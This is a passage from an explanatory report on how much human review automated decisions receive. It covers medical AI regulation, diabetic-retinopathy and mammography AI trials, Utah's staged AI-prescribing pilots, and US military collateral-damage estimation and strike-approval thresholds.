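The FDA issued the revision without asking for public comment, which was unusual for changes of this size (Gonzalez and Newberger, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, 2026). FDA Commissioner Marty Makary said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The previous version, from 2022, had drawn complaints that it was too strict. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, thought the FDA had added conditions that the statute arguably did not support.

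### A diagnosis without a clinician

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system in any field of medicine that could make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the images. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Staff in a primary care office photograph the patient's eyes. According to the American Academy of Ophthalmology (2018), the software then recommends either referral to an eye specialist or another screening in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor, it gives no result, and the office has to test again or refer the patient.

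Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, describe the study behind the decision. Abràmoff founded IDx, the company that makes the system. The researchers enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. The people taking the photographs had never photographed eyes before and received four hours of training. Professional photographers then took wider, three-dimensional images of the same eyes, and specialist readers who could not see the software's results graded them. The researchers could compare the two for 819 participants:

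| Specialist readers' finding | Software detected disease | Software did not detect disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than mild retinopathy | 173 | 25 | 198 |
| No or mild retinopathy | 65 | 556 | 621 |

Sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the system detected, was 87.2%. Specificity, the share of people without it whom the system cleared, was 90.7%. Both figures include a small correction because the researchers deliberately recruited extra people with high blood sugar. The targets agreed beforehand were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be a little below the target.

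A false alarm does limited harm because a specialist examines the patient's eyes before treating anything. So the software acts alone only when it finds no disease. Of the 581 people it cleared, 25 (about 4%) had more than mild retinopathy, and nobody would have reviewed their results.

Those errors could eventually lead to someone losing their sight, which is as irreversible as many of the harms for which other frameworks require a human decision. However, the system mostly missed less advanced cases. It detected all 16 people with the most advanced form of retinopathy, and 37 of the 38 whose disease threatened their vision. Under a more demanding standard that added cross-sectional scans of the retina, it detected 47 of 51. A missed early case can also be caught at the next screening, if the person comes back. The system would probably be in Category III on the forum's grid, because it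 diagnoses a condition that is serious but usually not urgent.

The alternative to the software was often no examination at all. Abràmoff and colleagues report that fewer than half of people with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations. They also cite studies in which ophthalmologists detected 33%, 34% or 73% of cases by examining eyes directly. Even at the 73% rate, ophthalmologists who examined half of the patients would find only about 37% of cases. If the software tested everyone and only half of those it flagged went to a specialist, about 44% of cases would still reach one. This comparison is rough because people who skip examinations may differ from those who attend, but it shows why requiring a specialist for every screening could leave more people blind.

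The autonomous software looks only for diabetic retinopathy, and it did not flag six participants whose eyes showed a possible sign of glaucoma, which an eye specialist might have noticed. The FDA therefore required the label to warn that the system does not screen for glaucoma. According to Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, the agency put the system in Class II with special requirements, including clinical performance data, operator training and a warning that follow-up care is critical. The maker accepts legal liability by contract, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes as exceptional.

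Makers of later, similar products could cite IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, when they applied for 510(k) clearance. The FDA cleared EyeArt in 2020 and AEYE-DS in November 2022. Innolitics' *AEYE-DS* lists a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 91% for that system in a trial of 531 people. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) has since reported three studies of AEYE-DS covering more than 1,200 patients. All three products screen for diabetic retinopathy and leave treatment to a specialist. Their role is much narrower than that of the AI that issues prescriptions in recent state pilots.

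### From categories to features and hazards

IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), known as N81, supplements N12 and also covers software inside medical hardware. It has a long list of features for makers to describe, rather than a new grid. The features cover the medical problem, who uses the software and where, how it works, and how it changes after release. For each feature, the maker asks why it matters to the intended use and what hazardous situations it could create.

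The forum moved in this direction because it doubted that rigid categories would always be possible or useful. Features affect one another, and their importance varies from product to product. For example, N81 compares two uses of software that relieves pain. Cancer patients having chemotherapy use it alongside medication, while people with osteoarthritis use it because they can't take other pain relief. The forum considers that the osteoarthritis version could carry more risk, since those patients have no alternative if it fails. The grid might instead rank the cancer version higher, because its users are more fragile.

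N81 also replaces the rough distinction between treating, driving and informing with a closer look at what the human does. Its four degrees of autonomy are:

| Degree | What the clinician or other user does |
|---|---|
| Non-autonomous | Considers the output before deciding |
| Supervised | Watches, and can intervene or stop the software |
| Conditionally autonomous | Sees only some cases, such as abnormal results |
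| Autonomous | Does not intervene before the output affects care |

The conditional degree is useful because it covers software that appears fully supervised but is only partly so. In one of N81's examples, software searches health records for people with prediabetes and shows a clinician those above a threshold. The clinician can correct a false alarm but never sees the patients the software missed. The forum still considers the risk fairly low, because a missed case of prediabetes is unlikely to lead to irreversible harm and primary care offers other chances to find it. The scan sorter has the same weakness, but the stakes are much higher because a patient whose stroke it fails to flag can lose brain tissue while the scan waits in the queue.

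The forum found no broad agreement on how to estimate how often software will fail, so it also suggests assuming that a failure happens and then estimating the chance of harm from other factors. In the invoice formula, this means setting p to 1, so the estimate depends only on the harm and the reviewer's catch rate.

N81 is less clear about whether to count human review when assigning a risk category. The forum recommends categorising software before any risk controls are applied, which suggests leaving out a reviewer whom the maker adds for safety. But it also treats the intended user and the degree of autonomy as features of the software, and these can lower the risk. A maker could therefore describe the same clinician as a risk control or as the intended user. N81 also gives no single correct category for a product, so regulators in two countries can assess the same features and disagree.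 A small company trying to find out which rules apply might reasonably prefer the old grid.

### Whether the clinician is paying attention

Both the grid and the American exclusion treat software more leniently when a clinician is supposed to check its output. DocNotes' *Clinical decision support* (2026) agrees that clinicians should understand a recommendation, but objects that explanations will vary in quality and that "automation bias is real". A doctor who accepts every suggestion provides little protection, yet the software is treated as leniently as if the doctor had checked each one. Research on human reviewers gives good reason to take this concern seriously.

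In 2014 the forum warned that users could get used to software and stop questioning it, and recommended telling them about its limitations. In N81, the forum adds that a clinician's involvement does not always reduce the hazards, and asks makers to consider whether too many notifications could make users stop responding to them. The FDA considers automation bias when interpreting the law. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the 2026 revision moved automation bias from the third criterion to the fourth, which concerns whether a clinician can independently review the recommendation. The FDA excludes time-critical uses because it reasons that urgency makes people more likely to over-rely on software.

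This accounts for the urgency of the illness but not the clinician's workload. A family doctor with ten minutes per patient may have no time to read the studies behind a recommendation, even if the patient could safely wait a month for treatment. In the FDA's examples of acceptable software, the clinician simply "is expected to have sufficient time and training".

The wording of the statute makes this harder to fix. The fourth criterion concerns what the maker intends the clinician to do, so a company can meet it with a good explanation that few doctors open. The FDA notes that developers may sometimes need usability testing. A stronger test would be an experiment like the one Langer and colleagues describe for the AI Act, run during a doctor's normal working day. A company that relies on doctors to catch its software's errors doesn't have to show how often they do, whereas the makers of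 IDx-DR had to show how often their software was wrong.

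## Breast screening and AI prescribing: review that varies by patient and over time

Canada's directive, the AI Act and the medical device rules mostly set the amount of human review for a whole product. A Swedish breast screening trial instead varied it by patient, and used software to decide whether a second radiologist would look at a woman's scan. Two prescribing pilots in Utah vary it over time, with doctors checking fewer prescriptions in stages as the software builds a track record.

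### A second radiologist for the riskiest scans

In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray). Radiologists are in short supply, so the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether software could pick out the scans that need two readers. According to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026), the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading, and excluded 19 from the analysis.

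In the AI group, the software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Lund University adds that the software also marked suspicious findings on the images for the radiologists.

A scan's score estimates how likely the woman is to have cancer. It doesn't measure stakes, because a missed cancer is about equally bad whatever the score. In the terms of the invoice example, L and c stay roughly the same from one scan to the next while p changes, and the second reader reads the scans with the highest p.

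The main results were:

| Measure | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that radiologists in the AI group also did 44.2% fewer readings. That is about 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2. False positives did not rise significantly. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an early safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

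Detection rates alone can mislead, because software can raise them by flagging harmless growths. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) therefore compares rates of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one. Screening either missed these cancers or they grew quickly afterwards. The trial aimed to show that the AI group's rate was not meaningfully worse, and it did. The rate was 12% lower, but *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, notes that this difference was not statistically significant.

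At these rates, with about 53,000 women in each group, screening found roughly 75 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Standard reading would presumably have found many of the other extra cancers at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. The panel considers overdiagnosis unlikely because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. This is reassuring but not conclusive, since tumours that grow too slowly to cause harm also tend to be small.

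### What the trial shows about moving attention

Radiologists probably found more cancers in the AI group because the software's marks and scores helped them see things they would have missed. Their concentration on the risky scans cannot fully explain the increase. Every woman in the comparison group had two readers, and no woman in the AI group got more human attention than that. Most got half as much.

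The Korean study AI-STREAM supports this. One radiologist read each scan, with no sorting into single and double reading. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that software support raised detection by 13.8% in the study.

MASAI's evidence for sorting is therefore indirect. If radiologists missed some cancers because low-scoring scans no longer had a second reader, the software's help must have made up for them. The trial can't show how many cancers were missed this way, because it introduced the sorting and the software's marks together. A trial with a third group, in which two radiologists read every scan with the marks, could separate the two effects.

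Still, MASAI measured whether human review worked, which the medical software rules in the previous section mostly assume. If radiologists had relaxed too much when the software gave a low score, the missed cancers would have appeared in the interval cancer rate. Gommers, quoted by AJMC, concludes that the results could justify using AI to ease the pressure on radiologists.

They don't justify leaving radiologists out, because at least one still read every image. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* estimated what would happen if radiologists skipped some examinations, using AI scores for 13,896 old ones that included an unusually large number of cancers. Skipping every examination that scored 1 to 5 would have avoided 54% of the reading and missed 15 of the 949 cancers that screening had found, or 1.6%.

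Suppose a programme screens 100,000 women and finds 5 cancers per 1,000. Skipping the low-scoring scans would then miss about 8 of the 500 cancers, or roughly one for every 7,000 unread scans. Reading those scans is a poor use of radiologists' limited time if that time could instead shorten the wait for women with symptoms. But each of the eight women would believe her scan was clear, and nobody would look at it again unless she developed symptoms or came back for the next round.

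Another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, comes closer to testing AI alone. In it, the software by itself detected 98% as many cancers as two radiologists (confidence interval 93% to 104%). But no woman depended on the software alone. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, radiologists also read the images, without seeing the AI's results, and scans that the software flagged went to a consensus conference.

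### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree with a licensing regulator to waive particular state rules for one company, initially for 12 months. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office is less willing to test software the more harm a wrong answer would do and the harder that harm would be to undo.

Its first prescribing pilot was with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for common medicines. The parties signed the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) in October 2025. Under the agreement, a patient proves their identity and photographs the label or pill bottle. The software checks for a more recent prescription and asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines. It can then renew the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days.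 It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance, and it must pass complex or contradictory cases to a physician.

Nolla Health's pilot, which began in October 2026, goes further because the AI writes first prescriptions. An adult with acne fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles, and the software decides whether to prescribe. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), it can choose only from preapproved topical treatments. It does not treat severe acne.

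Both pilots move through the same three forms of review:

| Form of review | Doctronic, original terms | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians approve every prescription before it goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Physicians review every prescription afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to 500 patients |
| Physicians review a sample afterwards | 5–10% of renewals each month | A regular sample |

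Accounts of Nolla's later stages differ. ASCO AI in Oncology describes daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes the company as promising reviews at least weekly, followed by a 10% sample each month. The company also says that a physician reviews every case that involves a side effect or that the software escalates, and that two physicians separately approve each of the first 100 patients' prescriptions.

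Nolla must spend at least four weeks in the first stage and at least eight in the second. To advance each time, it also needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

The state considers starting a treatment riskier than renewing one, yet Nolla needs prior approval for fewer patients than Doctronic does. This makes sense only if something other than the record keeps patients safe.

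### How much a clean record proves

Suppose that a certain kind of error affects a share p of prescriptions. If the cases are independent, the chance that n prescriptions in a row are free of it is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

A clean record would be very unlikely if p were large, so it is strong evidence against a large p. To estimate the highest plausible error rate, statisticians usually find the p at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a p of about 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the rule of three, which also gives the 75,000 error-free payments in the invoice example.

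No errors in 100 cases is therefore compatible with a true error rate of about 3%, and no errors in 500 cases with about 0.6%. Whether that is good enough depends on the error. A rate of 0.6% is excellent if the software's error is to recommend a cream that irritates the skin a little, but if the error puts someone in hospital, the same rate means 600 people hospitalised in every 100,000.

The chance of a clean record at different error rates shows the problem more directly:

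| True rate of the error | Chance of none in 100 patients | Chance of none in 500 patients | Expected cases in 100,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 0.6% | Almost zero | 5,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.7% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 61% | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 95% | 10 |

Nolla's first two stages will almost certainly reveal an error that affects one patient in 20, and very probably one that affects one in 100. But if the software seriously harms one patient in 1,000, there is still a 61% chance of no serious adverse event among 500 patients. The state would then reduce its review of software that would seriously harm about 100 of the next 100,000 patients.

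These figures assume that reviewers notice every error. If they catch only a share d, the highest plausible error rate rises to about 3 ÷ (n × d). For example, if reviewers catch half of the errors and find none in 100 patients, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 6%. Nolla's use of two physicians in the first stage should help, although both see the same photographs and answers. Some harms may also appear only after the stage ends.

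The 95% agreement target allows the company to pass even if physicians disagree with 5 of the first 100 prescriptions. By the same 5% standard, that result is compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 10%.

Once physicians start checking only a sample of prescriptions, the software can make several serious errors before anyone finds one. If physicians check 10% of prescriptions and catch every error in that sample, the software issues an average of ten bad prescriptions for each one they find. If they catch half, it issues 20. Reviewing every reported side effect catches some of the rest, but only if patients notice and report the effects.

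Adding patients to the early stages would help less than it seems. To show that a serious harm affects fewer than one patient in 10,000, Nolla would need about 30,000 patients with no such harm, and physicians would have to examine all of them. At that point the software would save very little work. Loosening review in stages is a good way to find frequent errors, but it can't show that a system is safe from rare disasters with any practical number of cases. The same limit applies when users relax approvals for software agents after a run of good results.

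### Why the drug list matters more

Limiting the drugs reduces L, the harm that an error can do, and this is clear without a record. For example, Nolla's AI can't prescribe isotretinoin, an oral treatment for severe acne that can cause serious birth defects if taken during pregnancy. If it could, its record over 500 patients might look perfect simply because no pregnant patient had received the drug by mistake. Leaving oral drugs off the list makes that error impossible from the first patient.

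With topical drugs, the most likely bad outcomes are irritation or acne that doesn't improve. Severe allergic reactions are rare. Patients can usually reverse the harm by stopping the treatment, and they will probably notice the problem because it is on their own face. In the earlier formula for reversible errors, q is high and r is low, so even an error rate of 3% might be tolerable. The list doesn't protect against every error, though. The software could mistake another disease for acne, and the patient might then put off seeing a doctor.

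Doctronic's list has 192 entries, and the possible harms range much more widely. It includes vitamin C and laxatives, but also the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. The software has no safe default for these blood thinners. Renewing one for someone who has started to bleed could be fatal, but so could refusing to renew it, because the drugs prevent strokes.

The original agreement let Doctronic stop getting approval before acting after 250 patients in total, an average of little more than one patient per drug. The company could have reached that threshold without renewing any prescriptions for blood thinners. The state has since changed the terms so that each group of medicines advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group. This is an improvement because results for heartburn pills no longer count as evidence about heart drugs.

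The groups may still be too broad. If they follow the classes on the drug list, aspirin and apixaban are in the same group, and most of the 250 prescriptions could be for aspirin. Even 250 error-free renewals of apixaban alone would be compatible with an error rate of 1.2%.

The state also removed two medicines from the list: flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms but can cause dangerous ones, and butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills. This probably did more to prevent rare deaths than any number of error-free months would have shown.

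### Doctronic's early results

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the pilot's first five months, when physicians still approved every renewal. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the rest, they asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one physician considered renewal appropriate in 97% of the cases where the AI recommended it.

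The 97% figure favors the software because a second physician saw a case only if the first had doubts, so a second opinion could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. A fairer test would also send some of the first physician's approvals to a colleague. The choice of measure matters because the software would miss a 95% target like Nolla's on the first figure and meet it on the second. The physicians also worked for Doctronic and the sample was small, although the state has started an independent evaluation.

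Doctors disagree with one another too, so 100% agreement with the AI would be an unreasonable target. *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides the State of Utah prepared for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other.

When the AI declined to renew a prescription, physicians thought it was too cautious 31% of the time. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz responded that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would spare some patients an unnecessary delay, but it would weaken the existing record as evidence, because that record came from a more cautious version. The state should arguably require a new period of full review after any such change.

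After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents, and rated the risk from disagreements between the AI and clinicians as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible vulnerabilities. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, most of which it planned to measure in later stages.

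### Objections from doctors and lawyers

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board signed a letter calling for the Doctronic pilot to be suspended immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It also argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, in which a doctor adjusts doses, looks for side effects and checks that the drug still works. Without this review, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

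The next day, the state refused to suspend the pilot. Its main reason, given in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), was that a physician still approved every renewal. Officials also replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the AI asks the same questions a doctor would.

That was a good answer in April, but it no longer applies once the pilot reaches its second stage. The board objected to software that renews prescriptions without a doctor, which is what the pilot is meant to lead to. The state cited human review as evidence that the pilot was safe while planning to remove most of that review.

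Doctronic's best reply to the board is that doctors often don't do what the letter describes. Doctronic argues in its proposal that clinicians frequently renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, or after a standard set of questions. If so, the software may be more careful than the usual process. Without it, patients who can't get an appointment may run out of medicine. The agreement also limits how many renewals a patient can get before they must see a clinician.

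The board's point about outdated treatment is harder to answer with the pilot's data. Someone whose blood pressure tablets have stopped working usually feels fine, so they will report no side effects and tell the software nothing has changed. Each renewal can look correct to a reviewer who sees the same answers. The harm is a stroke several years later, after a 12-month pilot has ended. A recent blood pressure reading would reveal the problem sooner than a larger sample of reviewed prescriptions. In May the state examined whether to require access to patients' health records, and its slides for the board list better use of those records among the pilot's improvements. The office and the board have also set up a joint working group.

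Nolla's pilot also raises a legal question. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. She asked whether the software is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed FDA review before launch. The Utah office says that, in general, its agreements cover only state law and do not interfere with the FDA's authority. The company is therefore responsible for making sure it complies with federal law.

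## Approval of military strikes

Under American procedures for air strikes, a person approves each planned strike, and that person must be more senior if planners expect more civilian casualties. These procedures vary the reviewer's rank, while the Swedish breast screening trial varied how many people checked a decision and Utah's pilots vary when people check it.

Nobody can undo a strike once the weapon lands, so reversibility does little to distinguish one strike from another. Some weapons can still be redirected before they land. Officials told Military Times in 2016 that they steer laser-guided bombs away from a target if civilians stray too close.

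### Proportionality and rules of engagement

The law of war lets armed forces attack only military targets and requires them to take feasible precautions to protect civilians. Attacks must also be proportionate. Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977), quoted in Defense Daily, prohibits attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". A commander may therefore lawfully order a strike that will almost certainly kill civilians, if the target is important enough. The test is based on what the commander expects beforehand, so a strike that kills far more people than anyone foresaw can still be lawful.

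There is no agreed way to weigh destroying a weapons depot against killing a family, so there is no numerical threshold for "excessive" civilian harm. Rules of engagement make this judgment more manageable. These orders specify whom forces may attack in a particular operation, by what means, and with whose permission. They are often stricter than the law, and leaders can change them during a war.

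### From the no-strike list to a casualty estimate

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) describes the American procedure in detail. A classified version has since replaced it, so some of these details may have changed. Under the 2015 rules, each regional command kept a no-strike list of hospitals, schools, places of worship, embassies and other protected sites. A site could lose its protection if the enemy used it for military purposes, such as storing weapons in a school. The regional commander or a designated officer could then approve an attack on it.

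For every proposed target, staff had to answer five questions:

1. Has someone positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians or protected sites within range of the weapon?
3. Could a different weapon or method spare them and still do the job?
4. If not, how many civilian casualties will the attack probably cause?
5. Is that excessive, and does the decision have to go to a higher commander?

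To answer the middle three questions, analysts worked through up to five levels of estimation. At each of the first four, they drew a hazard area around the target and looked for civilians or protected sites inside it. If they found none, they rated the strike "low" and stopped. Otherwise they went on to the next level, which usually shrank the hazard area by restricting the weapon.

| Level | What analysts examined | Weapons allowed if the rating was "low" |
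|---|---|---|
| 1 | The area that almost any conventional US weapon could affect | Almost any conventional weapon |
| 2 | The area that guided weapons could affect | Guided weapons |
| 3 | The area for one particular weapon and fuse setting | That weapon and setting |
| 4 | The strength of nearby buildings, usually with the warhead set to explode underground or inside the target | That weapon and setting |
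| 5 | The number of civilian casualties to expect | The weapon already analysed, sometimes only by day or by night |

The planners thus first responded to a risk to civilians by changing the strike, perhaps with a smaller bomb or a delayed fuse. Like the short drug list in Nolla's acne pilot, this limits the harm without relying on anybody to catch an error. At the first three levels, a "low" rating still allowed a chance of just under 10% of seriously wounding an unprotected person at the edge of the hazard area.

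Only Level 5 produced a number of casualties. Some targets always needed it, including power stations and other sites that served both soldiers and civilians. For each building that the weapon would affect, the formula was

expected casualties = affected floor area (in thousands of square feet) × people per thousand square feet × casualty factor.

The casualty factor was either 1 or 0.25. For people indoors near a guided bomb that exploded underground or inside its target, it was 1 if any part of their building lay in the inner half of the hazard radius, and 0.25 if the building lay only in the outer half.

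### The casualty cut-off value

Analysts then compared their estimate with the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian casualties that a commander could accept without asking a superior. If the estimate was higher, the strike needed approval from the Defense Secretary or the president, unless they had delegated that power.

The cut-off limited a commander's authority but did not determine whether a strike was lawful. That depended partly on the target's importance, so a strike could be lawful above the cut-off if the target was vital, or unlawful below it if the target was trivial.

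Suppose a colonel may approve strikes with no expected civilian casualties, a general may approve strikes with up to 10, and only the Defense Secretary may approve anything higher. Militants are keeping rockets in a warehouse near an apartment block that has 20,000 square feet of floor space. A large bomb would affect half of the block, and that half is entirely in the outer part of the hazard area. The planners' tables list 2 people per thousand square feet by day, when most residents are out, and 6 at night.

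| Plan | Expected civilian casualties | Who can approve it |
|---|---|---|
| Small bomb that doesn't reach the block | 0 | Colonel |
| Large bomb by day | 10 × 2 × 0.25 = 5 | General |
| Large bomb at night | 10 × 6 × 0.25 = 15 | Defense Secretary |

The colonel can approve the strike if the small bomb will destroy the rockets. If the rockets are in a deep basement and only the large bomb will work, the general can approve a daytime strike. If the militants are about to move the rockets after dark, the strike has to happen at night and the Defense Secretary has to decide.

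Small changes in the inputs can also change who has the authority to approve a strike. If one corner of the block lay in the inner half of the hazard area, the casualty factor would rise to 1 and the daytime estimate to 20, which is beyond the general's authority. An outdated population table can have the opposite effect. If families fleeing from elsewhere have tripled the number of people in the block, the general could approve a daytime strike on an estimate of 5 when the correct estimate would be 15.

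### What asking a superior achieves

The cut-off began partly as a way to stop lawyers from delaying strikes, according to Peter Gersten, a former deputy commander in the campaign against Islamic State. On 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan, a drone crew watched a man they had identified as the Taliban leader Mullah Omar walk to a car. A military lawyer refused to allow a strike because the four people around him might be civilians. Gersten, who was helping to run the drone operation, told Defense Daily that the four were bodyguards. Omar drove away, and Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, later agreed on casualty limits in advance so that commanders could act without such an argument.

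Gersten's account also raises doubts about how much senior approval adds. During the campaign against Islamic State, he sometimes woke General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to ask for authority to accept around 15 casualties. Gersten said Austin agreed "100 times out of 100".

Taken at face value, that is a catch rate of zero. But Gersten may have called only when the case was strong, which would have left Austin little to catch. A general on the phone at night also knows little beyond what the caller says. Having to wake a four-star general may still discourage officers from proposing weak strikes. Chris Woods, then director of the monitoring group Airwars, told the same outlet that lower cut-offs led to less civilian harm, and that the numbers made commanders think about the people on the ground. The approval record can't show whether officers held back weak strikes, because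 it leaves out the strikes nobody proposed.

### How the thresholds moved

Former officers and officials have given these figures to Military Times and Defense Daily:

| Campaign | Reported casualty limit |
|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 | 30 |
| Iraq, from 2007 | Up to 26 for some targets |
| Afghanistan, 2010 | 9 |
| Islamic State, before late 2015 | Zero for most targets |
| Islamic State, by April 2016 | Up to 10 in some areas |

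In late 2015 the Pentagon also let Lieutenant General Sean MacFarland, the commander of the campaign against Islamic State, approve riskier strikes that had previously required Central Command's approval. The White House kept authority over the riskiest strikes. The stated reason for the change was that targets could escape while officers waited for an answer. The strikes were no less dangerous to people living nearby, but Washington had become less willing to wait and more willing to accept civilian deaths. A less senior officer could therefore approve a strike with the same estimated civilian toll.

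The Pentagon removed numerical cut-offs for civilian deaths from its doctrine in 2018. A spokesman told Defense Daily that they were not "effective or useful". David Deptula, a retired general, argued that a limit of zero prolongs wars and gives groups like Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch replied that without a number, nothing forces commanders to discuss how many civilian deaths are acceptable. The legal duty of proportionality still applies, and rules of engagement can still require higher approval for sensitive strikes on other grounds. But without a cut-off, it is harder to show that an officer should have asked permission.

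The Pentagon then took a different approach, releasing an action plan on civilian harm in August 2022 and a formal instruction in December 2023, as the Lieber Institute's *The New U.S. Department of Defense Instruction on Civilian Harm Mitigation* (2023) describes. Nearly 200 staff worked on civilian protection. They studied daily life in combat zones, and some acted as a "red team" that argued against proposed strikes. This could help more than a senior officer's signature, because the staff brought information that the officer might lack.

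Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut most of the civilian-protection programme in 2025. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reports that every commander he polled had opposed eliminating it. Central Command warned of "an increased risk of target misidentification". By the start of the war with Iran in February 2026, about two dozen staff remained across the military, including one of Central Command's original 16. ProPublica reported that the administration had lowered the level of authorisation needed for lethal force and widened the categories of people forces could target.

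The policy is still formally in place, and a June memorandum from the Department of War (2026), the Pentagon's new name, cites the 2023 instruction. But the DoD Inspector General (2026), the department's internal watchdog, found that the department had not fully carried out any of the action plan's 11 objectives and might not be complying with a policy that federal law requires. A proposal from April would restore 70 full-time posts.

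### How good the estimates are

The 2015 method made cautious assumptions about many things it could not measure. Analysts rounded hazard distances and casualty totals up. They counted human shields as protected civilians when they didn't know whether the shields were there willingly. Canada's questionnaire treats uncertainty the opposite way. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told commanders never to treat an estimate as a precise count.

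The method left out several dangers altogether:

- weapons that malfunction;
- people whose presence nobody can predict, such as pedestrians and passing drivers;
- secondary explosions, for example from ammunition stored in the target.

A strike in Mosul on 17 March 2017 shows how much the approver's information can matter. An American aircraft dropped a single bomb to kill two Islamic State snipers on the second floor of a building. According to the Pentagon, the bomb set off explosives that the group had planted there, and more than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance for two days. Defense Daily reports that the general who approved the strike did not know the civilians were inside, and that the investigating officer concluded the general would have refused if he had known.

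The most serious weakness is that the casualty formula can't correct for misidentified targets. The Joint Chiefs of Staff noted in 2015 that misidentification causes most incidents of collateral damage. If a database lists a school as a barracks, analysts may count nobody inside as a civilian. The estimate could then be zero, which would let a relatively junior officer approve the strike, even though this kind of mistake most needs a senior reviewer.

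Comparing past estimates with actual civilian deaths would show how often the estimates are wrong, but little such work has been published. Marc Garlasco, who helped choose targets in Iraq in 2003 and later investigated strikes for the United Nations, told Defense Daily that the military never makes this comparison, partly because it had stopped sending investigators to the sites. Larry Lewis, who co-wrote a 2010 study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, said that predicted and actual outcomes differ and that the Pentagon needs statistics to calibrate its tools. The Pentagon said that it updates its method using analysis of past strikes, but that isolating the effect of one estimation tool is generally impractical because civilian deaths have many causes.

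Independent investigators have instead compared actual deaths with the military's own counts after strikes. Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal's *The Uncounted* (2017) examined nearly 150 air strike sites in northern Iraq and found that one in five coalition strikes had killed a civilian, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. This doesn't directly test the estimates made before the strikes, but a military that misses most deaths afterwards can't learn much about whether its estimates were right. Its ability to learn has probably declined since, because, according to The Intercept (2026), the Pentagon has scrapped a database of civilian harm records and begun developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments.

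### Target recommendations in Gaza

AI can propose targets much faster than intelligence officers could before. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that the military had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza but had produced 100 in a day with AI.

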